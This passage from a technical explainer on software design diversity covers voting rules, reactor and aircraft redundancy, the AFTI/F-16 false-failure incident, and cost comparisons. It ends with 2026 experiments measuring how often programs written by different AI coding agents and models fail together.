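The industry asked for more flexibility on the fourth point, which requires manual controls. The staff refused because, without those controls, operators would have no way to perform critical functions by hand if the digital system failed. The Commission's final text keeps the requirement but lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant is just as safe.

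The rules are still changing. The NRC's regulations already cited the 1991 edition of an engineering standard for reactor safety systems, and in December 2025 the agency proposed adopting the 2018 edition (NRC, 2025). In November 2026 it published draft changes to separate guidance on digital upgrades. The draft would remove wording that plant owners had taken to rule out digital replacements for reactor protection systems, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026). Both were proposals when published, and neither is the 2023 policy itself.

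### Operating experience and false trips

Reactors rarely need an emergency shutdown, so experience accumulates slowly. If 100 reactors each needed one trip a year for 30 years, their protection systems would face 3,000 demands. If there were no failures, an engineer could be 95 percent confident only that the systems failed on fewer than about one demand in 1,000. The record would provide much less evidence about any particular design, and less still about how often two diverse systems fail together.

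Campbell's figures concern control systems, which keep a reactor running normally. One utility reported that after digital upgrades, trips associated with the upgraded equipment fell by 95 percent for feedwater controls and 83 percent for turbine controls at its boiling water reactors, and by 74 percent for turbine controls at its pressurised water reactors. Fewer disturbances mean that the protection system has to act less often. But the percentages come from one utility, are given without trip counts, and do not measure how often digital protection systems fail.

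A second protection system also adds false trips, which these figures do not cover, because either system can stop the reactor. Voting within each system keeps the total down. If each of three channels has a 1 percent chance of giving a false signal in some period, and any one of them can trip the reactor, the chance of a false trip is about 3 percent. If two of the three have to agree, it is about 0.03 percent. A second system of the same kind doubles this to 0.06 percent, still only a fiftieth of the 3 percent risk for one system without voting. This calculation assumes that the channels give false signals independently.

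According to Kelly's figures, Darlington's four reactors could together earn about $3.8 million to $6.8 million a day, depending on the price of electricity, so a false trip that shut down one reactor for a day would lose roughly $1 million to $1.7 million. If a second shutdown system caused one such trip every five years, it would cost about $200,000 to $340,000 a year for each reactor.

Other unnecessary actions can be more dangerous than an unnecessary reactor trip. The NRC asks reviewers to treat a digital fault that starts equipment unnecessarily as a possible cause of an accident. Letting either of two systems act alone is therefore harder to justify for opening a valve that could drain coolant than for inserting the rods that stop the reactor.

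## Deciding what to do when versions disagree

Darlington's two shutdown systems never have to agree, because either can stop the reactor. Most systems with several versions need an *adjudicator*, which is a voter, comparator or rule that turns their outputs into one action. The adjudicator is usually a program, and it can fail like any other. Suppose three versions fail independently, each with probability 0.001. With a perfect two-out-of-three voter, the system would fail with probability about 0.000003. If the voter itself fails once in 100,000 decisions, the total rises to about 0.000013, and the improvement factor over a single version drops from 334 to 77.

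An adjudicator can also do harm by rejecting correct answers, as when the comparison between channels shut down all three primary computers on the China Airlines A330. Rushby warns in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Fault-Masking and Transient-Recovery Model* (1991) that the software that manages redundant flight computers is complex enough to become the main source of unreliability.

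### Correct programs that disagree

Versions can disagree even when none of them has a fault. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) describes how this happens when programs calculate a number with limited precision and then base a decision on it. Two programs that do the same arithmetic in a different order round at different points, so they get slightly different results, which can lead to different decisions.

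Suppose a relief valve must open at 100 bar or above, and the controller calculates the pressure from other measurements. Three correct programs get 99.99, 100.00 and 100.01, all within the permitted error. The first would keep the valve shut and the other two would open it, so a majority vote opens it. Either outcome is acceptable this close to the limit, but if the system treats an outvoted version as faulty and switches it off, it loses a working program.

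A second decision can leave no majority. Suppose the valve must open fully at 300 degrees or more and halfway below that. The same three programs calculate 300.1, 299.9 and 300.1 degrees. The first keeps the valve shut, the second opens it halfway and the third opens it fully.

Rounding can resolve this disagreement, but it creates others. If each program rounds the pressure to the nearest whole bar, all three get 100 and open the valve. But if they calculate 99.49, 99.50 and 99.51, they round to 99, 100 and 100, and disagree again. A tolerance has the same defect. If the programs treat any pressure within 0.05 bar of the limit as having reached it, they will disagree when their results fall on either side of 99.95.

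Neither remedy makes this disagreement rarer. If the pressure is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110 bar, and the three results span 0.02 bar, they will fall on both sides of the limit about once in 1,000 readings, whether the effective limit is 100, 99.5 or 99.95. More precise arithmetic would make the disagreement rarer, but Brilliant and colleagues showed that consistent results cannot be guaranteed when versions make such comparisons.

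A tolerance helps when testing whether two values, such as angles, are equal, because separately calculated numbers rarely match to the last digit. Knight and Leveson supplied a shared comparison function for this reason.

### Five voting rules

A similar difficulty arises when voters compare numbers from different programs. Suppose five versions, A to E, calculate a pressure that is really 100.00 bar. In the first case, A, B and C get 99.99, 100.00 and 100.01, while D and E share a fault and both get 87.00. In the second case, C has that fault too.

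| Rule | What it selects | D and E share the fault | C, D and E share the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact majority | An answer that more than half the versions give | No decision | 87.00 |
| Majority within 0.05 bar | An answer from a group of more than half that nearly match | About 100.00 | 87.00 |
| Median | The middle answer in order of size | 99.99 | 87.00 |
| Consensus | The most common answer, even without a majority | 87.00 | 87.00 |
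| Maximum likelihood | The answer most likely to be right, given each version's record | 100.00 | 87.00 |

Consensus voting chooses the wrong answer in the first case because it requires exact matches here, and the only two identical answers are the wrong ones. With a tolerance of 0.05 bar, it would choose the group around 100.00.

Maximum-likelihood voting needs an estimate of each version's reliability. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, set out the calculation. Let pᵢ be the probability that version i is right, and r the number of possible answers. The rule assumes that versions fail independently and that all wrong answers are equally likely, so version i gives any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − pᵢ)/(r − 1). Comparing the possible answers then comes down to giving each version a weight of

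wᵢ = (r − 1)pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

and multiplying together the weights of the versions that gave the same answer.

Suppose past tests put the reliability of A and C at 0.9, B at 0.99, and D and E at 0.7. The first case has four different answers, so r can be set to 4, as in one of the methods Kim and colleagues tried. A and C then have weights of 27 each, B has 297, and D and E have 7 each. D and E both gave 87.00, so that answer scores 7 × 7 = 49, and B's answer has the highest score. The scores of all four answers add up to 400, so the probability that B's answer is right is 297/400, or 74 percent.

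In the second case r is 3, and 87.00 scores 392 against 198 for B's answer. If D and E had been right only 60 percent of the time in past tests, B's answer would have won. A correct minority with a good record can therefore win even when most versions give the same wrong answer, which is not possible under any of the other four rules.

Those four rules can pick an answer without assuming that the versions fail independently. The assumption matters only when an engineer predicts how often the rules will be right. Maximum-likelihood voting, however, assumes independence when it picks the answer. It multiplies the weights of D and E as if they were separate evidence, although E's answer adds nothing if both programs have the same fault.

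Kim and colleagues tested the rule on the twenty accelerometer programs from the NASA experiment, as they were before acceptance testing. The programs failed on between 0.4 and 63 percent of inputs, and their failures were strongly correlated. The researchers used 500 random tests to estimate each program's reliability and another 500 to compare the voting rules. Maximum-likelihood voting usually did better than majority or consensus voting, mainly because it could give the worst programs less weight.

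Maximum-likelihood voting also had some striking failures. In one group of five programs, the best was right on all 500 tests, while consensus voting was right on 494, majority voting on 486 and maximum-likelihood voting on 481. The weaker programs must sometimes have agreed on a wrong answer and outweighed the best one. Because of such exceptions, Kim and colleagues were concerned about using maximum-likelihood voting where lives are at stake. It also requires extra testing to estimate each program's reliability.

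A tolerance has to be wide enough to accept correct answers that differ, but a wide tolerance also accepts wrong ones. Kim and colleagues give an example with five outputs, one of 3.4 and four of 3.3, where anything from 3.4 to 3.6 is acceptable. A voter with a tolerance slightly above 0.1 treats all five as the same answer. If it then picks one at random, it has a four in five chance of being wrong.

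The experimental X-29A aircraft had a more dangerous version of this problem. Its computers used the airspeed reading from a nose probe as long as it was close enough to the readings from two side probes. The engineers had allowed a wide difference because the readings could differ in some kinds of flight even when nothing was wrong. According to Rushby, a simulation run after the aircraft had already made 162 flights showed that if the nose probe failed and read zero at low speed, the computers would still accept the reading and the aircraft would go out of control.

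The median needs no tolerance to choose a value, and it stays within the range of the correct answers as long as fewer than half the versions are wrong. If one of three sensors drifts by 14 percent of its full range, the average moves by nearly 5 percent of that range, while the median moves no further than the next correct reading. However, the median works only for quantities that can be put in order.

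Voting on related outputs one at a time can also produce a combination that no version chose. Suppose three trains approach a junction that has room for only two. One version stops train A, another stops B and the third stops C. Each train's signal then gets two votes for green, and all three trains proceed. Bishop therefore says the voter must select a consistent set of outputs.

### Making versions agree before they decide

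Designers can avoid many of these disagreements with *cross-check points*, places in the program where the versions compare their intermediate results and select one value to continue with. In the valve example, the three programs would vote on the pressure before comparing it with the limit. If they all used the median, 100.00, all three would open the valve.

Cross-checking the pressure works only if every version calculates it, in compatible units, before making the decision. A programmer who found a way to decide from temperature and flow without calculating the pressure could not use that method. The versions also have to wait for each other at each cross-check point, so a slow one can delay the rest. The more cross-check points the specification contains, the more it fixes the order of the work and the quantities each program must calculate, as in UCLA's landing study.

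Bishop thinks it is unclear how much diversity cross-check points remove in practice. Most faults in the experiments were inside particular modules and came from gaps in programmers' knowledge or difficulties with the specification, so cross-check points between modules would still leave programmers free to implement each module differently. He adds that identical computers often need such points too, because their sensor readings can differ slightly. The loss of diversity is likely to be greatest when the points fall inside the calculations the designers most wanted to diversify.

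### Carrying on or stopping

When versions still disagree, a system can either continue with the majority result or stop. The table compares a voting triple with a fail-safe pair that stops when its two versions disagree. The first three columns are from Bishop, and the last follows from the same assumptions.

| Chance that a version has no faults | Triple has a fault-free majority | Pair has at least one fault-free version | Pair has exactly one faulty version |
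|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 75% | 84% | 94% | 38% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 18% |

The pair is safer, but it stops more often. Even when each version has a 90 percent chance of being fault-free, 18 percent of pairs contain exactly one faulty version, and these pairs stop whenever the fault produces a wrong output. A triple with one faulty version would keep working.

A railway can usually respond to a disagreement by stopping trains. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish system, used around Gothenburg, that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results. They also describe the Airbus A310's control system for the slats and flaps, which extend from the wings for take-off and landing. The system disconnected itself if its two programs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, and the pilots could still land safely without it. The delay prevented brief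 timing differences from disconnecting the system, but it would also have let a real fault persist during the delay.

The flight control system as a whole has to keep working, so when Airbus's paired channels disagree, they hand over to another computer. The designers of the AFTI/F-16, an experimental American fighter, wanted it to keep flying after two failures, even though it had three computers instead of the usual four. After one failure, neither of the remaining two could outvote the other, so each computer also tested itself to help identify the faulty one. The specification required a 95 percent chance of remaining fully operational after a second similar failure. If the self-tests could not identify the faulty computer, control was supposed to pass to a simpler analogue backup.

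### Three working computers that rejected each other

The AFTI/F-16's three computers ran identical software, so it was not an example of design diversity, but the computers still had to interpret disagreements. They ran on separate clocks, and each sampled the sensors at slightly different times. *AFTI/F-16 Digital Flight Control System Experience* (Mackall, 1983) reports that engineers hoped this would make the computers more independent and the system more resistant to lightning and electromagnetic interference.

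The computers tolerated differences of up to 15 percent between their commands. But parts of the control program amplified small differences in the inputs, so even harmless ones could make the commands differ by more than the limit. Ground tests revealed this problem, and the engineers reduced the amplification. They also knew that unlucky timing might make several computers appear to fail at once, but accepted the risk.

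It happened on flight 44. Mackall (1988), in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*, gives the sequence:

1. The pilot was flying at about 170 knots with a rudder pedal fully pressed. Around that speed, the program began to reduce the pedal's effect to keep the aircraft controllable.
2. Sensor noise and the difference in timing gave the computers airspeeds that differed by 3 knots, so they let through different amounts of the pedal command.
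3. Each computer used its own amount as the starting value for an integrator, a calculation that adds up its input over time. Their commands to the canards, small control surfaces near the front of the aircraft, moved further apart.
4. Each computer concluded that the other two had failed.
5. The analogue backup should have taken over, but the designers had ruled out two simultaneous failures, and a further oversight in the software prevented the switch.

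The pilot could not reset the system and landed with one computer in control. No hardware had failed. The aircraft had lost all its redundancy because three working computers had made slightly different measurements near a threshold.

This was the worst of many false alarms. In 118 flights, Mackall counted 15 false failures caused by the design, three of unknown cause, and one real failure, a displaced pin in the wiring. The specification set no limit on how often the system could wrongly report a failure. Its target for loss of control covered only hardware and was set on the assumption that the software would detect failures correctly.

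An adjudicator can introduce a fault of its own, as happened in one attempted repair. A switch in the roll-control software had sometimes changed position in one computer but not in the others. The engineers made the computers vote on its position, and the change passed extensive tests, but the fault returned on the next attempt at the same manoeuvre. Mackall reports that the program took the vote correctly, then ignored the result and used each computer's own value.

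Mackall blamed much of the trouble on the separate clocks, because nobody could test every possible timing difference. Regenie, Chacon and Lock (1986), in *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems*, attributed seven of nine in-flight failures to timing differences when the program changed mode. But they concluded that complexity mattered more than whether the clocks were synchronised. An experimental backup system on another aircraft, the F-8, also had unsynchronised computers but had no problems in ground or flight tests. It used different software from the main system, its computers did not exchange data, and the actuators combined the computers' commands.

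Synchronised clocks would have let the AFTI/F-16's computers use the same sensor readings, and identical programs should then give identical answers. But separately written programs could still disagree because of rounding, so the F-8's approach of comparing less is more useful to designers who want diverse software.

### Where disagreement is easy to handle

Simple outputs, such as whether a signal should be red or green, are the easiest to compare. A railway interlocking system works mostly from on-or-off information, so its programs have no rounding differences to resolve. Comparing control-surface angles requires a tolerance, and written answers from AI models are even harder to compare because two correct answers may share few words.

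A safe state also simplifies the decision, because the system does not have to work out which version is right. Bishop adds that some disagreements are harmless. When a reactor is at its trip limit, either tripping it or leaving it running is acceptable, and if conditions get worse, both programs will soon signal a trip.

Having time to correct a mistake helps in the same way. Most control programs receive new measurements many times a second. If one version commands slightly too much elevator, the aircraft's response appears in the next readings and the versions adjust. Bishop therefore thinks many continuous control systems could manage without cross-check points. On flight 44, however, the integrators had stored the difference between the computers, whose commands moved further apart even as new measurements arrived.

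## What diversity costs and what else the money could buy

A project that builds several versions of a program pays once for the work they share, such as the requirements and the tests of the complete system. It pays separately for each version's design, coding, unit tests and certification evidence. At Darlington, each of the two shutdown programs needed its own inspection. The project also has to pay for an adjudicator and for settling disagreements between versions, which a single program doesn't require.

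### Why three versions cost less than three times as much

Call the shared work S, the work that every version repeats M, and the new work A. One version costs S + M, and N versions cost S + NM + A. The figures in this example are invented:

| | One version | Two versions | Three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: requirements, system tests | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Multiplied: design, coding, unit tests, evidence | 55 | 110 | 165 |
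| New: adjudicator, reconciling disagreements | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 170 | 225 |

If one version costs 100, three cost 225, because the project does the shared work only once. Three would cost more than 300 only if the new work cost more than 90.

Laprie, Arlat and colleagues (1990) estimated similar totals in *Definition and Analysis of Hardware- and Software-Fault-Tolerant Architectures*. Two versions checked by an acceptance test would cost an average of 1.75 times as much as one program, with a range of 1.33 to 2.17. Three versions and a voter would cost an average of 2.25 times as much, with a range of 1.78 to 2.71. They modelled these costs by starting from a typical breakdown of software spending and estimating how much each activity would grow.

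Measured costs are much scarcer. Knight and Leveson's students logged about 48 hours per program, or 144 hours for three, but this covers only the work repeated for each program. The effort of coordinating teams depends heavily on the specification. Three teams would have asked about 450 questions at the rate of the NASA experiment, and about 33 at the rate of the Iowa–Rockwell one.

Updates may raise the cost ratio, because programmers have to change and retest every version. Suppose a typical change takes 20 units of shared work and 80 units that must be repeated for each version, and reconciling the versions adds 15. The change then takes 100 units with one version and 275 with three. Over decades of service, the total cost of a three-version system could therefore be closer to three times that of a single program than the development cost alone would indicate.

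### Spending the same money on one program

In the first example, a buyer with 225 units can have three versions or spend an extra 125 on a single program. Suppose 40 of the original 100 went on testing and analysis. The single program can then have 165 units of it, about four times as much. If it failed on one input in 1,000 before, the result depends on how productive the extra testing is:

| How the failure rate falls as testing grows | Failure rate of the single program | Improvement factor |
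|---|---|---|
| With the square root of the testing | 0.00049 | 2.0 |
| In proportion to the testing | 0.00024 | 4.1 |
| With the square of the testing | 0.00006 | 17 |

If voting brings an improvement factor of 4, the lower of the two NASA figures, three versions are the better purchase only in the first row. With Knight and Leveson's factor of 19, they are the better purchase in every row, though only slightly in the last. Choosing between testing and diversity therefore requires knowing the productivity of testing and the improvement from voting, and buyers usually don't know either.

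The money could also pay for mathematical inspection, a simpler design or a different method of analysis instead of more tests of the same kind. Any of these might help find faults that the existing tests would take years to expose. This possibility favours the single program, but nobody can estimate its value from a testing curve.

Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, include a formal model of the choice by McAllister and Keith Scott. They assume that a program with failure probability p costs p^(−α), where α sets how steeply the cost rises as p falls. With α = 1, reducing failures tenfold costs ten times as much. Three versions that vote with improvement factor F can each fail F times as often as the system is allowed to, so together they cost 3(Fp)^(−α). This is less than the cost of one program if

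F^α > 3.

The break-even factor is therefore 9 when α is 0.5, 3 when α is 1, and 1.7 when α is 2. Diversity is more attractive when reliability is expensive, because each version can avoid the steepest part of the cost curve.

McAllister and Scott assume that the versions fail independently. In their model, with α = 1 and a target system failure rate of one in 1,000, three versions cost 163 units and a single program costs 1,000. For a target of one in 100,000, three versions cost 1,642 units and a single program costs 100,000. Three versions can still cost less when their failures are substantially dependent. If dependence limited the improvement in failure rate over a single version to a factor of 19, three versions would cost about 15,800 units for the second target, less than a sixth of the cost of a single program.

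Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the voter is free and perfect, so McAllister and Scott's 163 units exclude it. When they instead assume that it costs as much as an equally reliable version, the total rises to 4,012 units. The system can't be more reliable than its voter, so the buyer pays at least as much for the voter as for a single program that meets the reliability target, and must still buy three versions. But voters are usually much simpler than the programs whose outputs they compare. If a voter cost a tenth as much as an equally reliable version, the cheapest system would cost about 425 units, again less than a single program.

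The second assumption leaves out the fixed cost of writing a program. McAllister and Scott omit it because it does not change how reliable each version should be, but it does affect the comparison, since three versions incur it three times. In the example with the free voter, the single program would be cheaper if the fixed cost exceeded 418 units per program.

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion to Hatton's. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that Sha asked whether a project with limited time and money should produce one program or three, and almost always favoured one. Dividing a fixed budget makes each version worse. Suppose a program's failure rate is inversely proportional to the effort spent on it. If one program with the whole budget fails on 10 percent of inputs, each of three programs with a third of the budget fails on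 30 percent, and a majority vote among them fails on 21.6 percent even if their failures are independent. If the single program fails on 0.1 percent, the vote fails on 0.0027 percent. With independent failures, the vote is more reliable when the single program would fail on less than about 4 percent of inputs, and shared faults would lower that threshold.

### Hatton's case for several ordinary versions

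Hatton (1997), in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, concluded that several versions were more reliable than one good version and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive. Littlewood and colleagues, in a reply with the same title, explain that Hatton did not need the versions to fail independently. He compared the failure rates of a voted system and a state-of-the-art program, each relative to that of an ordinary program. If the voted system reduces failures by a larger factor, a buyer should prefer three ordinary versions.

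The first ratio is 19 in the Knight–Leveson data. The second is harder to estimate. Bishop estimates that good conventional development leaves between 0.1 and 1 fault per thousand lines, whereas the Knight–Leveson programs had about 3. Fault counts are a poor guide to failure rates, but if the two were proportional, a good single program would fail between 3 and 30 times less often than one of the Knight–Leveson programs. The factor of 19 lies inside that range, so three ordinary versions would fail less often than some good single programs and more often than others.

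Hatton went further and argued that diversity becomes better value as the reliability target rises. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on two sets of data. When they removed the best Knight–Leveson programs, the improvement factor fell from 15 to as low as 8, which supports Hatton. The NASA programs showed roughly the reverse. The researchers had run them in six operating states with different simulated sensor failures:

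| Failure rate of a single version | Failure rate of a voted triple | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000038 | 0.000018 | 2.1 |
| 0.000073 | 0.000017 | 4.3 |
| 0.000083 | 0.000017 | 4.9 |
| 0.000472 | 0.00014 | 3.4 |
| 0.006387 | 0.0001 | 64 |
| 0.028928 | 0.0024 | 12 |

Voting helped most in the two states where single versions failed most often. In the state where single versions were most reliable, voting only halved the failures, and a buyer would probably have done better to pay for more testing.

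Littlewood and colleagues accept that this comparison is limited because neither experiment was designed to study how reliability affects dependence. The NASA figures compare the same twenty programs under easier and harder conditions, rather than better programs with worse ones. Still, the figures are enough to undermine a general rule. In Littlewood and colleagues' own models, dependence could rise or fall as programs improved, and they judged Hatton's claim that diversity is always more cost-effective "not trustworthy".

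### Voting compared with other ways of finding faults

Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, tried several uses of the money on the same programs. They applied five techniques to separately written versions of one program:

- voting among the versions
- run-time assertions, which are checks that programmers insert into the code
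- functional testing, with extra tests chosen from the structure of the code
- code reading by stepwise abstraction, in which readers work out what each part of the program does
- static data-flow analysis, which traces how a program sets and uses its variables without running it

The readers had to work from code without comments, according to the thesis *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*.

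Bishop reports that comparing the versions exposed 123 of 270 faults and that no other method found more, so every method missed more than half. Methods that find equally many faults can still differ in value, because voting needs several programs and code reading needs only one. But a buyer who spent all the extra money on testing would probably leave in place the faults that cause correlated failures.

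Versions can also be useful before release, through back-to-back testing, which compares their outputs on the same inputs. In the repeat of PODS, this method found 31 of 33 faults. According to Bishop, one of the two it missed was a small error within the permitted tolerance, and the other may not have been a fault at all. The testers reran the programs after each correction, which exposed faults that other faults had hidden. On the launch interceptor programs, back-to-back testing found 18 of 27 faults, the same number as methods that took more labour.

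Suppose two versions each fail on 0.5 percent of inputs, independently and with different wrong answers. A tester needs about 300 random inputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing them disagree. Checking one version by hand would take about 600 inputs for the same chance of finding a failure, and someone would have to work out each correct answer in advance. If both versions gave the same wrong answer on nine-tenths of the inputs where either failed, the comparison would need about 5,700 inputs, which a computer can often run at little expense.

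According to Vouk and McAllister's report, this method is worth its cost only if a tester can run between 2 and 10 comparisons for the price of one ordinary test and needs enough tests to justify building the equipment. It is not worth its cost if the only failures of concern are obvious ones, such as crashes, or if the correct answers are already on file.

Comparing versions is often cheaper during maintenance, because the old and new releases of a program already provide two versions. A team translating a program from FORTRAN to C, for example, can convert a few routines at a time and compare the results with the original's after each step. Vouk and McAllister also mention the SAS Institute, which ran parallel calculations when it moved its statistical software to different computers.

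A buyer who wants the second version only for testing can stop maintaining it after release and save the cost of the adjudicator and of updating both versions. A buyer who keeps both versions in service can't simply add the gain from testing to the gain from voting, because voting no longer has to mask the faults that testers have removed.

### Insurance against one bad project

A customer who will commission only one system can treat a second version as protection in case the first turns out badly. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) analyses this protection for a pair that fails only when both versions fail, such as two reactor shutdown systems.

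Suppose each of two projects has a 10 percent chance of producing a program that misses its reliability target. If the quality of one program is independent of the quality of the other, both miss the target in only 1 percent of cases. A pair never fails more often than its better member, so at least 99 percent of pairs meet the target. This is true even if two bad programs always fail on exactly the same inputs, because the calculation requires independent projects, not independent failures. A manager can partly arrange for the projects to be independent.

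A buyer can therefore accept less certainty from each project. Suppose the goal is a 90 percent chance of a system that will almost certainly never fail in service. A single program needs a 90 percent chance of being that good. In a pair, each version needs only 68 percent, and in a voted triple, 80 percent. If any one of three versions is enough, each needs 54 percent. (Popov and colleagues print 46 percent in this last case, but that is each version's permitted chance of falling short.)

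The value of a second version depends on how long the system will run. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, 78 percent of programs failed at least once in the million tests, but only 22 percent of pairs with one program from each university ever failed together, so the second version reduced the risk of any failure by a factor of 3.5. For the average pair, the factor was about 10 over 10,000 inputs and 64 on a single input. The single-input figure would badly mislead a customer whose system must run for decades without failing.

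Diversity also costs more than the price of the second version. Popov and colleagues point out that regulators often want both versions to pass their assessment. If each has a 5 percent chance of being too poor to accept, the chance that at least one delays the project is nearly 10 percent. The customer therefore accepts a higher risk of delay and extra expense in return for a lower safety risk.

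Requiring two teams to use different development methods gives more protection against both programs being faulty when nobody knows which method is better. Suppose method A produces a faulty program 10 percent of the time and method B 40 percent. If one team uses A and the other uses B, both programs are faulty 4 percent of the time. If each team picks its method by tossing a coin, the figure is 6.25 percent. The teams would have to choose A more than two-thirds of the time to do better than the mixed pair. Using A for both programs would lower the figure to 1 percent, but a manager could choose that with confidence only if they already knew A was better.

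Writing several programs from the same requirements does not protect against mistakes in those requirements, so money spent on examining the requirements, or on a backup that uses different measurements, may buy more safety than money spent on another program.

### Versions that already exist

Diversity is cheapest when somebody else has already paid to develop the versions. For example, a developer worried about compiler errors can compile one program with several of the dozens of C compilers that exist. The Boeing 777's flight computers have this kind of protection. The buyer pays mainly for extra hardware and testing.

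Independent compilers seem to make the same mistake unusually rarely. Researchers who compared C compilers on randomly generated programs reported about 300 bugs in three years and never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. Most of the bugs were in the parts that optimize code, where each compiler has its own internal design and the shared definition of C matters less. But the comparison would have missed a mistake that every compiler made, and it did not cover some rarely used features of the language.

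Large, mature existing products can be good value for the same reason. Popov and colleagues expect two such products to contain many faults each but share few, and cite some evidence from database software.

Protecting against mistakes in the source code itself still requires separately written programs. AI coding agents can now write these cheaply, but the shared work and the new work remain. If the multiplied work in the first example fell to a tenth of its cost, three versions would still cost about 1.5 times as much as one.

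## Programs written by different AI models

Coding agents, AI tools that can write, run and correct programs by themselves, have made it cheap to write the same program many times. But in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) suggested that AI models might share oversights, as people with similar education do. He hoped for more research before anyone called AI-written versions adequate for safety applications. Three experiments from June and July 2026 provide some of that research.

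### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification, word for word, to five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The agents ran 23 models between them, and each model was asked to write one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69. The agents received the same examples and comparison function as the students in 1986, and the researchers used the same kind of acceptance test. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed. Among the other 21, only four gave wrong answers, five crashed, and in twelve cases the agent did not produce the required program.

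The researchers then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of their own reference program. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. If the programs failed independently, 115 joint failures would be expected, most of them due to one very poor program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, only about 31 joint failures would be expected, but 429 would still have occurred.

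Nearly all the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

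Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explains a smaller group of failures well, in which programs used an angle test that is equivalent to the intended one in exact arithmetic but not when the comparison function keeps only six digits. It explains the circle mistake less convincingly, because a requirement that three points fit inside a circle is not ambiguous. That mistake looks more like the misconceptions Knight and Leveson found among their students.

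### What voting gained

Voting in threes lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and much of this gain came from outvoting the worst program. That program accounted for more than half of the 48 programs' roughly 18,600 failures. On 10,050 inputs it was the only one that failed, so any two other programs would outvote it.

The published figures are consistent with 18 programs, including the worst one, all failing on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible triples, 5,406 contain at least two of these 18 programs and so fail on all 419 inputs. One other pair of programs shared ten failures, so the 46 triples containing that pair also fail. The total is 5,452 failing triples, with an average of 130.99 failures across all triples, which matches the paper exactly.

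Of the 47 programs that remain without the worst one, 17 fail on the same 419 inputs, and 4,760 of the 16,215 possible triples contain at least two of those 17. The average single program then fails 173 times and the average triple 123 times, so the improvement factor drops from 3.0 to 1.4. Ron and colleagues do not report this result, but it follows from their numbers.

Voting helps so little because more than a third of the programs made the same mistake. A program picked at random has a 37.5 percent chance of being one that fails on the 419 inputs. The chance that a majority makes the mistake is still 31 percent with three programs and 27 percent with five.

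The students' programs failed more often individually than the agents' did, 702 times on average, but their triples failed only 37 times, compared with 131 for the agents' triples. The two teams drew their test inputs separately, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the students' programs never came as close to having a majority fail on the same input, since at most 8 of the 27 did so.

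Using different languages gave almost no protection. The published figures imply that the 18 programs with the mistake were 8 of the 17 written in Rust, 5 of the 13 in Pascal and 5 of the 18 in Python. In a triple with one program in each language, the mistake would win the majority vote 32 percent of the time, slightly more often than in a random triple.

Using different agents helped a little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65 percent of same-agent pairs and 55 percent of different-agent pairs. Codex was the exception, since none of its 11 admitted programs failed. A buyer who had known this beforehand would have done better with one Codex program than with a random triple.

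### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification may happen to make one mistake unusually likely. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) instead used 224 programming-contest problems, leaving out those that nearly every model solved or failed. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust in response to three prompts: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded the 41 percent that failed any of three basic tests.

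They counted a voting group as reliable on a problem only if its majority answer was right on every test. On this measure, single programs scored 0.88, groups of three 0.90 and groups of five 0.91. With five versions, failures therefore fell from 12 percent to 9 percent, an improvement factor of about 1.3. (The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with another of their figures, that 68 percent of the retained programs passed every test. It may leave out the edge cases.)

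The researchers also calculated how much voting would have gained if the programs had failed independently, and divided the actual gain by this. Groups of five achieved 0.44 of the possible gain, so independence would have raised reliability to about 0.95. The table shows how this share changed when all the versions in a group had the same model, language or prompt:

| | Three versions, all the same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, all the same | Five versions, mixed |
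|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The figures for mixed groups are similar because most random groups contain more than one model, language and prompt. Limiting a group to one model removes almost half the benefit of voting, limiting it to one language removes about a sixth, and limiting it to one prompt removes very little. With three versions, programs from each of the twelve models benefited more from being combined with other models' programs than with more programs from the same model.

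Yet same-model groups of five were more reliable in absolute terms, at 0.94 compared with 0.91 for mixed groups, because the basic tests removed more programs from weak models than from strong ones. Suppose that 60 programs from a strong model and 15 from a weak one pass these tests on some problem. The strong model's programs make up four-fifths of those that pass, but they form about 5.5 million same-model groups of five, while the weak model's form only 3,003. The average for same-model groups is therefore mostly an average for strong models.

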